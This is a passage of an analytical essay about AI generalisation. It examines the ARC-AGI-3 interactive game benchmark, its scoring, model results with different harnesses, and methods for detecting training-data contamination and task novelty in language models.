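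That prediction looks wrong after the mathematics of 2026. Patel describes hundreds of important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had spent decades trying to reach, and it would be strange if none had needed a new way of seeing the problem. A narrower version of the prediction could still be right. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. People chose the Navier–Stokes problem and stated it precisely long before any model worked on it, so it was already what Roitblat calls *well-structured*, with a definite test for a correct answer.

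Roitblat's list of 17 contributions is weaker evidence than it seems, because not everything on it counts as help with solving a particular problem. A network's layout is comparable to the inborn structure of a child's brain, which we don't usually count as help when the child solves a problem. Training examples, prompts and the choice of problem can count as help, because they can contain part of the answer to a particular task.

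Like Maudlin, he argues that passing a test can't show how the system passed it. In his version of the look-up table, people label every possible ARC pattern with its rule, and the model only reports the labels. Labelling every pattern is impossible, since a single 30-by-30 grid in ten colours can be filled in 10^900 ways. But people could label many typical patterns, and a model trained on those might do well on the test. His logical point is correct, but it applies to every experiment, and researchers deal with it by changing the test until the rival explanation would predict failure.

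### Whose generalisation is it?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agrees that preparation hides a weakness. In November 2025 he told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He thinks current models resemble a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect that student to have the better career.

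Sutton goes further, and Patel records him as saying that when a network does generalise well, "the researchers did it." *Gradient descent*, the procedure that adjusts the weights, finds some solution to the training problems. If several solutions fit, Sutton sees nothing in the procedure that makes it more likely to find the one that will work elsewhere, so people keep changing the set-up until the network happens to find it. Patel pointed out that models had progressed from sums to olympiad problems. Sutton replied that if a problem has only one solution, finding it isn't generalisation. That reply makes his claim difficult to test on mathematics. Programming is a better test, because many different programs can do the same job. Patel reported that models were increasingly choosing designs that experienced developers liked.

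Companies' spending is some evidence for the objection. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a supply chain of firms that build practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if the labs were close to building a system that learns like a person, since such a system could presumably pick up these skills on the job. Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, later compared training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs. According to Patel, most of the gain in data came from improved filtering and artificial examples.

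Javed asks who would generate the artificial data if all the engineers at the big labs went on holiday. When he posed the question, the answer was still mostly people, but that is becoming less obvious. Patel notes that Anthropic reported its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, compared with under 1% in February. If models took over the preparation entirely, Roitblat would have to give up the claim that the intelligence comes from people. Sutskever's comparison would still hold if the next model needed its 10,000 hours, no matter who had written the exercises.

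In 2025 Sutskever also expected that making models a hundred times larger would help without transforming what they could do, and that progress would again depend on new research. The results of 2026 don't show whether he was right, because the labs increased computing power and changed their methods at the same time. His claim about generalisation is easier to test. Researchers could give people and a model the same unfamiliar task and the same small amount of practice, then change the task and compare how much of their skill the people and the model retain.

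## Unfamiliar games without instructions: the ARC-AGI-3 results

ARC Prize ran something close to that experiment in 2026. It gave people and models the same unfamiliar games, which changed from level to level, and counted the moves each player needed. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published on 25 March, described the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" and reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI models. By 17 November a model had scored 100%.

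### What the player sees

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may be able to press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, reports that a model was told that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that it should reply with its chosen action. It wasn't told what counted as winning.

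In the game code-named cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player must work out that the goal is to reproduce the pattern in the top left corner. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games' longer names because they could give hints.

People designed every game using only core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and collide. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game's first level is an easy tutorial. Later levels add new mechanics and combine them with the old ones, so a player who hasn't understood the early levels should get stuck.

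The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate programs combined. They then had software play at random to find levels that could be beaten by luck. Outside the tutorials, random play was not supposed to win more than once in 10,000 tries.

ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and kept 55 "semi-private" games to test companies' models over the internet. The other 55 are "fully private" and are for its offline competition. The secret games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so a score on the public games is much weaker evidence of skill at unfamiliar games than a score on the secret ones.

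### The human newcomers

ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, once each, and half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes. A game qualified if at least two people completed all its levels.

The human score of 100% therefore means that at least one person could solve each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

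### How the scoring works

The score depends on action efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI completes it in *a* actions, then

level score = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

An unfinished level scores zero. Reasoning, taking notes and running code don't count as actions.

Suppose five of the ten testers finish the third level of a game, in 14, 18, 20, 26 and 45 actions. The baseline is the middle result, 20. An AI that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)² = 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, here 100 actions, where finishing would score only 4%.

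An AI that finishes in 10 actions earns the maximum credit for fast play. The paper's text and *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for the games, both give this maximum as 115%. But the paper's equation squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow about 132%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the third is worth 3/15 of the total, so a score of 64% on it adds 12.8 points. A second cap limits the game's score to the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that finishes only the first four levels can't get more than 10/15, or about 67%, however fast it plays. Fast play on one level can make up for slow play on another, so a perfect score doesn't require matching people on every level.

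The paper's baseline, the "upper-median best" human, is almost the same as the median number of actions among players who completed the level, though the name suggests an unusually good player. ARC Prize described the baseline as that median in September, when it compared GPT-6 Astra with people. The two could differ when an even number of people finish, because the paper takes the slower of the middle two, while an ordinary median is halfway between them. If four people needed 14, 18, 26 and 45 actions, the paper's baseline would be 26 and the ordinary median would be 22.

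Both versions leave out everyone who failed the level, so beating the baseline is harder than beating a typical tester. But ARC Prize paid testers a $5 bonus for each game they solved and nothing extra for solving it in few moves. They might have used fewer moves if they had been paid to. OpenAI notes that models don't know how ARC Prize will score them either.

### From under 1% to 100%

The scores in the table are for the semi-private games. ARC Prize now reports results with two harnesses, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* defines. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features from the model's own company to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

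| Model and date in 2026 | Standard or earlier official harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | 0.4% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
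| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the results of 4 December. ARC Prize's results page doesn't list the harness used for each figure, but Fable 5.2's 97.7% is so far above the model's Standard score that it presumably comes from the Provider Adapter.

Many other models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. On the same results page, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3 in October. Skill at the older puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee skill at the games, where a player has to choose which evidence to collect.

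### Beating a level without learning the game

The early failures are informative because ARC Prize could compare the models' actions with their stated reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from the spring of 2026, covers 160 runs. Staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used coding models to compare the runs with it, and checked the findings by hand.

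The most common failure was recognizing what an action did without working out how to use it. By its sixth step in the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another dipped it in paint. It never used these facts to form a plan to copy the target, and it scored 0%.

Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the Atari game Breakout. The models' other guesses included Tetris, Frogger and Pong. These models wasted moves on rules from a different game, although knowing about other games could help a player form a first guess.

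Sometimes a model won a level without understanding the game. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level could be completed despite this mistake, but the second required the player to match shapes and push things. Opus built on its mistake, theorizing that it should click on each target to fill it, and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the game.

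A correct discovery didn't always lead to a usable plan. In the game ar25, Opus identified by step 4 that movements were mirrored, and it won the first level. On the second level, it discovered at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then made up rules about punching holes.

ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle on a theory too soon and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea, but it kept considering others and didn't turn the right one into a plan. The comparison isn't quite even, because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in ordinary tests, so ARC Prize had to use a special mode that drew out more explanation.

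### How GPT-6 Astra played

Astra's play in September looked very different. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact notation as it went along. In the game s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms that can grow and shrink, one of its notes read:

`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the note lists changes to make in order. Other notes recorded which cell to click for each operation, or gave the turn number and the player's position, direction and whether it was carrying anything. ARC Prize had seen other models keep notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and dense.

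These notes connect what each control does to the player's goal, which Opus didn't do in cd82. But ARC Prize chose the examples and didn't publish a count of Astra's misunderstandings to compare with the spring analysis. The scores are better evidence because the last two levels of a five-level game carry 60% of the weight and depend on mechanics from earlier levels. A model that kept winning first levels by luck, as Opus did in ka59, couldn't score close to 99.9%.

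With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. This run scored 98.6%, and the 99.9% score came from a run with lower reasoning effort.

ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games, because it thought an AI would need far more exploration. The finding is strong evidence that Astra could learn these games from very little experience, because a model that tried moves at random until something worked would use far more actions than a person.

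The measure favours a player that thinks for a long time before each move. People could also think as long as they liked, but ARC Prize asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes, and most people find it easier to press a key and see what happens than to work out the result in advance. Astra's use of fewer actions therefore doesn't show that it needed less effort or understood the games better than the people who solved them.

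### What the harnesses keep

The Next Web journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) gave the sceptical reading on 6 September in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. (She is not the Sarah Constantin who wrote about percepts and concepts.) The same model, Astra, had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's harness and 99.9% with the one that used OpenAI's features.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The company looked at some of the attempts and found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It kept the past moves and some brief notes, but the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. That limit allows at most 42 full screens at one character per cell, and Opus 4.7 was past its 200th step when it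 discovered the moving mirror in ar25.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. *Compaction* replaces a long conversation with a summary instead of cutting off its beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text.

This makes some of the spring failures look less serious. A model that can't retain its reasoning may well keep reconsidering what sort of game it is playing, as GPT-5.5 did. Forgetting explains Opus's mistake in ka59 less well, since Opus carried the wrong theory from one level to the next.

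The headline about Astra overstates how much the harness helped. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in July and scored 38.3% on the easier public games, whereas Astra scored 99.9% on the harder secret ones. With only its own notes, Astra scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol had with the official harness. Both the model and the harness made a large difference.

ARC Prize's results for Astra at different levels of reasoning effort help to show what the adapter contributed:

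| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, extra reasoning hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7% even with the reasoning effort set to "none". If that setting does what its name suggests, Astra had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game. Oddly, "none" beat "low" with the Standard harness. Perhaps Astra wrote more of its thinking into the visible notes when it couldn't reason privately, and so lost less of it, but ARC Prize doesn't explain the result.

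### Writing the game's rules as code

Other harnesses do more than preserve a model's memory. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one in which the model writes a small program that imitates the game. The program reduces the screen to the few facts that matter and predicts how an action will change them. After each real move, the model compares the prediction with what happened and corrects the program if they differ. Once the model judges the program reliable, it can search for a winning sequence by running the program, without taking any actions in the game.

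Suppose the program predicts that pressing "left" will move a blue square from column 5 to column 4, but the square doesn't move. The model might add a rule that grey cells block movement, then check that the rule also fits earlier moves. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test. GPT-5.5 scored 50.2%.

The model wrote the rules of each game as a program itself, but people had told it to write such a program, test it against what had already happened in the game, and use it to search for plans. This advice about how to learn is much less help than being told the rules, but the human testers received no such advice.

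Scores on the public games need extra caution because developers can study those games beforehand. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists self-reported scores of 99.0%, 99.9% and 100% from July. The best official score on the secret games at that time was 30.2%. ARC Prize also published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying what people did.

ARC Prize concludes that a specialised harness's success on games its builders had seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones, but the foundation's own evidence is more mixed. It hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested them on the full public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but the score stayed at 0% on bp35. Neither game was among the three, so the harness apparently helped with one unfamiliar game but not the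 other.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and patrols, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols. It also wrote one to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize regards such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

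### Agents that run offline

The competition entries run offline, so they can't use the largest commercial models, and they rely even more on their harnesses. In August 2025, Tufa Labs won a preview competition with a score of 12.58% on three hidden games. Its program trained a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen. This made its exploration better informed than random play, but it still depended on chance to find a win.

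For the first milestone prize of the 2026 competition, which closed on 30 June, the same team used an open-source language model with 27 billion weights. ARC Prize explains that the model played by writing and running Python code, and could view the board as a picture, as text or in enlarged sections. When its conversation grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest messages. Tufa Labs found that its staff's hand-made tools lowered the score and the model did better when it improvised.

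The second-placed entry had more help of that kind. It showed a model pictures of the board and asked it to choose up to four actions at a time. When the program needed to explore, fixed rules directed its clicks towards small, button-like shapes in rare colours and away from types of object that had never reacted. Those rules reflect a person's idea of how such games usually work.

By December, Tufa Labs had won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. Frieder reports 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for an agent that ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor. The agent tested ideas about the rules with short series of actions. It kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable code, which remained after older parts of the conversation were gone. It didn't adjust any weights on the test games, so it learned each game through its session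 and its files.

These scores are similar to what the strongest commercial models get with the Standard harness, though on different games. They make it hard to argue that only an enormous model can learn this way. But the entrants prepared their systems for this test, and Frieder's entry switched partway through to weights trained by reinforcement learning, so the scores are weaker evidence that a system can manage an unfamiliar kind of task without preparation. Nobody has yet won the $700,000 Grand Prize, which requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

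### Is remembering one's own reasoning a form of help?

OpenAI argues that retained reasoning is part of the model. The company trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex preserve it, so a test that deletes it doesn't measure the system people use. The comparison with people also supports this view, because the human testers remembered why they had made their last move, and someone who lost every thought after each key press would probably do badly too.

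Retaining a model's reasoning gives it no information about the games, unlike supplying a rule to click on small bright shapes. ARC Prize's technical paper allows a model to use any tools its company has put behind its public API. The paper also predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up behind the API, as step-by-step reasoning did.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for several reasons. The harness gives a model all the information needed to solve each game and leaves the model to decide what is worth writing down, which is part of learning. The foundation believes that a future AGI should succeed under these conditions. The foundation can also read the model's notes, whereas it can't see the reasoning that the Provider Adapter carries forward. Using a common harness also allows a direct comparison between companies.

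According to The Decoder, Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue". He considered this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. Since September the foundation has published both kinds of score.

OpenAI has the better argument on whether AI can learn an unfamiliar task. A model's memory should count as part of the model, just as a child's memory counts as part of the child, if the developers fixed how it works before they saw the task and use it for everything else. The Standard score measures something narrower, how well a model can select and write down what it will need. Advice or tools made for these games should not count as part of the model, because they can contain some of the solution.

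### What it cost

Astra's best run used the Provider Adapter harness and cost $18,817 for the 55 semi-private games, or about $342 a game. Its best run with the Standard harness scored much lower and cost $26,098, or about $475 a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra could remember what it had worked out instead of working it out again, and it used 49% fewer tokens on games it solved with both harnesses.

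ARC Prize paid human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each success. A fair comparison should include the cost of failed attempts. If only two people in ten solve a game, the lowest rate ARC Prize accepted, each solution costs about $69. At that rate, Astra was still about five times as expensive as people.

The foundation also estimates that the electricity to power a tester's brain would cost 0.067 cents per game. It considers this a closer comparison with AI, since most of the tester's fee pays for their time. But Astra's bill presumably covers chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity. A fair comparison of energy would require knowing how much electricity Astra used, which the foundation doesn't report.

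Some harnesses are far cheaper. On the community leaderboard, a coding agent by Sergey Rodionov scored 99.0% on the 25 public games for $400. That is $16 a game, about what a person was paid for trying and solving one. The public games are easier and the score is self-reported, but the high cost of Astra's runs is probably not a lasting difference between people and machines.

### What the games leave out

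ARC Prize acknowledges that ARC-AGI-3 has "a tightly bounded scope and format". It says the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent "the complexity and open-endedness of the real world".

A deterministic game always responds the same way to the same action in the same situation, so one careful experiment can establish a rule permanently. In hide-and-seek, by contrast, a child who has hidden behind the curtain twice may choose the sofa next time because the dog has started checking the curtain. The ARC-AGI-3 games do contain things that pursue goals, such as the patrols in tu93, but once a program like Astra's has the right rule, it can predict a patrol exactly.

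The games also have a definite end, and the software shows the player which level it has reached. Astra had to discover how to win, but it knew from its instructions that it was playing a game and should try to win, and it could tell it had succeeded when it reached a new level. The dog in the story would have to notice for itself that the children had started a game, and it might hide for ten minutes without finding out whether it was doing well or the children had stopped playing.

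## Whether the task was new to the system

ARC Prize kept the games in Astra's best test secret, so Astra had almost certainly never played them. It could still have trained on many similar games. When ARC Prize analysed Astra's play in September 2026, it didn't say whether OpenAI had trained the model on such games.

Novamente's programmers could have listed every trick their dogs had learned, but nobody can make such a list for a model trained on a large part of the internet. AI companies rarely publish their training data, and there would be too much for anyone to read if they did. Software can search the data for a particular question, but it could miss a translation or a forum discussion from which the model learned the answer. The model might also have practised on thousands of questions of the same type.

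### Four grades of novelty

Suppose a dog has watched a thousand videos of hide-and-seek before it first plays. How new a game is to the dog then depends on how closely the game resembles the videos, and the same is true of a language model and its training data:

| Grade | For a language model | For the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | A question from its training data, word for word | A round from one of the videos, with the same children in the same hiding places |
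| Reworded item | The same question translated, or with different names | The same round after someone has repainted the room |
| New item from a known family | A freshly written question of a familiar type | Hide-and-seek in a garden that none of the videos showed |
| New family | A type of problem absent from its training | A game with different rules and goals from any in the videos |

Hide-and-seek is a new family of tasks for a dog that has only played fetch. If a second dog has watched videos of children playing hide-and-seek, even a game in an unfamiliar garden is only a new item from a family it knows. The videos have already shown it that one player hides, another searches and then they swap, which is much of what the first dog has to work out. The second dog still has to learn some things the videos don't teach, such as how to keep its tail out of sight.

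The children could test how far the dog depends on the videos by switching to sardines, a game in which a player who finds the hider squeezes in and hides too. If the dog keeps barking at each discovery, it is following the videos, but if it starts squeezing in after a few rounds, it has learned something they didn't show. Whether sardines counts as a new family is debatable, and ARC Prize's comparison of program lengths would be hard to apply to games in a garden.

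*Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) similarly separates exact copies of test questions from paraphrases and other superficial changes. Removing only the exact copies from the training data doesn't rule out contamination. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which training on masked or otherwise altered test questions raised scores almost as much as training on clean examples from the same domain.

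### Looking for the test in the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test questions. Outsiders can do this only for models whose developers have published the data. A match shows that the question wasn't new. Finding no match is much weaker evidence that it was new, because simple text searches miss paraphrases, as *LastingBench* (2025) points out, and can also miss translations.

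With closed models, researchers have to look in the answers for signs that the model has memorized the test. One method hides an option in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Knowledge of the subject can be enough to supply the right answer, but it gives no obvious way to tell which wrong answers the test's author chose. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models filled in hidden options from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, far more often than expected by chance. Some wrong options are easy to guess, though, such as Sydney in a question about the capital of Australia.

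Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, developed a more general method. They ask a model to predict the next token at chosen points in a passage, then ask again after showing it other passages from the same dataset. The extra passages usually improve the predictions if the dataset is new to the model, because they show it the style and vocabulary, but tend to make them worse if the model has memorised the dataset. With one small model, the extra passages corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11 in a patent text it had trained on, but corrected 10 and spoiled 1 in a patent text from 2025 that it hadn't seen.

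On 11 open models with known training data, the method correctly picked which of two datasets a model had trained on about 95% of the time. It worked badly on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as assistants instead of continuing the text. For Kimi-k2.6 and two DeepSeek models, datasets that had probably been in the training data scored about the same as material from 2026.

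Lau and colleagues think the models' ability is part of the problem. If a model already predicts nearly every token correctly, extra passages can change very few of its predictions. The method therefore becomes less sensitive as models improve, and people most want to check the results of the strongest models. A clean result also applies only to the model tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that none of these methods can guarantee that a test will stay out of future training data.

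### Questions newer than the model

Researchers can test a model on questions published after its training data ends, so that they don't have to search the data for those questions. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, collects problems from competition websites and records their release dates. If a model does much better on problems released before its training cut-off than on later ones, it may have memorised some of the earlier ones.

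Testing a model on problems published after its training cut-off needs no access to the training data, but it does require knowing the cut-off date, which companies don't always give. The later problems may also be harder than the earlier ones. Because programming competitions keep setting similar types of problem, a good score on the later ones shows only that the model can solve new problems of familiar types.

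Dates can also be a poor guide to what a model has encountered. *AssayBench* (2026), which tests predictions about the results of biological experiments, reports that performance dropped on the newest experiments. For Gemini 3 Pro, an experiment's citation count explained most of the apparent effect of its date. This is consistent with memorisation, because a model has more chances to learn the result of an experiment that many people write about. If so, an old but obscure experiment could be almost as new to the model as one published last month. Leading models still did better than other systems on the newest experiments, so memory can't be their only advantage.

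Testers can also write new questions to match an old test. Scale AI, a data company, did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Many models did worse on the new questions, but the leading ones did not.

### Familiar problems in disguise

Researchers can also alter a problem to make a remembered solution harder to recognise. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, did this with planning problems, such as stacking blocks in a given order or delivering packages by truck. They generated 45 new problems for each of eight problem types from a 2023 planning competition. The models received the complete rules, starting position and goal in a formal language, and software checked every plan.

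The researchers then replaced every meaningful name with a random string. An action like "drive truck1 paris london" might become "qzv k41 m07 x93". The problem underneath stays the same, so the change makes no difference to conventional planning programs, the best of which solved 234 of the 360 problems. It did make a difference to language models:

| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names | Drop |
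|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

The drop in performance when familiar names are replaced with meaningless ones has become much smaller, though it hasn't vanished. A drop doesn't prove memorisation, since people would also find it harder to plan deliveries if every truck and city had a meaningless name.

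Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight disguised problem types, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, but never the other four. Its total fell by seven in each group when the problems were disguised, from 104 to 97 on the recognised types and from 141 to 134 on the others. If its score had depended on recognition, it should have lost more on the types it didn't recognise, so this is good evidence that the model was doing more than recalling familiar puzzles. But it received all the rules, and formal planning problems are a well-known family, so the experiment doesn't show that it could learn a new family of problems.

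Other studies found larger effects. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) reports that meaningless names badly hurt the performance of models that planned for themselves in a block-stacking puzzle, but hardly affected models that only translated the problem into a formal language. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) used an optimisation procedure to find especially damaging names, which caused steep drops in the performance of two open reasoning models, Qwen3-Next-80B and gpt-oss-120b. Another model, o4-mini, could recover the original names when asked to translate the disguised problem. Disguises can therefore still greatly reduce performance, at least in models weaker than the best commercial ones.

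Models usually receive the colours in ARC puzzles as digits, so they can propose rules based on the digits' numerical values. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, the ConceptARC study from Mitchell's group. In one puzzle the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects, but Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. When the researchers replaced the digits with other symbols, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell substantially. They conclude that scores with the usual digits overestimate how well models do more generally.

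*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that can solve a puzzle can also answer other questions about it. GPT-5.4, at a low reasoning setting, produced the correct grid for 84.2% of public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. It also answered five other types of question about each puzzle, such as defining the rule and inverting it. Its scores on the separate types ranged from 73.6% to 85.1%, and it passed all five for 46.6% of puzzles, compared with the 34% expected if its mistakes had been independent. A model that had only memorised the output grids should have done far worse on the other questions.

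### Secret puzzles and the colour code

A model can't train on test questions that stay secret. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that, according to Poetiq, many language models did significantly worse on ARC's semi-private puzzles than on its public ones. A likely reason is that the models had trained on the public puzzles, although the two sets may also have differed in difficulty. The semi-private puzzles could also leak, because ARC Prize has to send them to the companies' servers to test commercial models.

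A model may know a lot about a type of puzzle without having seen the examples kept secret for testing. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported that when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included the words "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours ARC uses for 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only digits and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model couldn't have worked out the colours from the puzzle, since any digit could have stood for any colour.

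Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, inferred that ARC data was represented in the model well enough for it to recognise the format from the arrangement of the digits. Partly on this evidence, the foundation suspected that exposure to ARC-like data was helping models, though it couldn't tell whether the exposure was accidental or intentional.

The evidence convincingly shows that ARC puzzles were a familiar type of problem for this model. It doesn't show that Google trained the model on secret puzzles, or even heavily on public ones, because the model could also have learned the colour code from papers and software about ARC.

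The foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* explains how training could help a model score well on a secret test even if none of the test puzzles leaked. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. Any secret puzzle of the same kind will then probably be close to one the model has practised, leaving it little to work out during the test. This is why ARC Prize made the secret games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, though a developer could still generate a much wider variety of practice games.

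### Invented worlds and unusual languages

A tester who invents a world or a language after a model's training has ended can be sure that the exact task is new. The model may still have trained on similar tasks, as XLand's agents had before they were tested on its held-out games. Testers can also go beyond a model's training by using real languages that rarely appear online, such as Kalamang.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) applied this idea to programming. Sharma and Chopra gave five models 80 problems to solve in deliberately strange languages, including Brainfuck and Shakespeare. Leading models solved the same problems every time in Python or JavaScript, and any program that can be written in Python can in principle be written in these languages too. The five models solved between 0% and 11% of the problems in the strange languages.

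Unfamiliarity isn't the only possible cause of this striking difference. Brainfuck has just eight commands, each a single character, so even simple programs are long and easy to get wrong. An experienced programmer would do worse in it too. These languages also aren't entirely new to the models, since people have published guides to them.

A follow-up a few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), tested coding agents, which can run programs and see the results. The agents adapted by metaprogramming, which means writing programs that produce other programs. For example, an agent might write a Python program that prints the Brainfuck code it needs. This avoids much of the difficulty of working in a strange language, but the agent still has to understand the language well enough to generate correct code. Metaprogramming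 is a sensible way to handle an unfamiliar task, and it would have been hard to predict from the earlier scores. The six agents' results differed far more on the strange languages than on ordinary coding tests.

### Practice games: cheating or schooling?

ARC Prize objects to two kinds of preparation for its games. In *ARC-AGI-3*, "task-specific overfitting" means preparing a system with knowledge of the exact games it will be tested on. "Domain-specific overfitting" means preparing it for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, such as by training it on many artificial lookalikes. The foundation wants its official scores to resemble those of a person visiting the test centre for the first time. If a developer has trained a model on lookalikes, much of the credit for the score belongs to the developer.

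The case for allowing practice is that people learn this way too. Schools set pupils hundreds of sums so that they can do new ones, and this isn't considered cheating. ARC Prize publishes training puzzles so that test-takers can learn the format and the basic ideas. OpenAI said it had trained o3 on 75% of the public training set for ARC-AGI-1, which it described as a tiny fraction of the model's training data. Chollet replied that the public training set was meant for this.

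Whether practice is a problem depends on what someone claims the score shows. A pupil who has practised long division and can now divide new numbers has learned long division, but that is little evidence of how quickly they would learn an unfamiliar language such as Kalamang. Similarly, if a model has practised on a million grid puzzles, a high score is good evidence that it has learned to solve grid puzzles but weak evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar kind of task. The comparison also leaves out the amount of practice, since a pupil does far fewer than a million sums.

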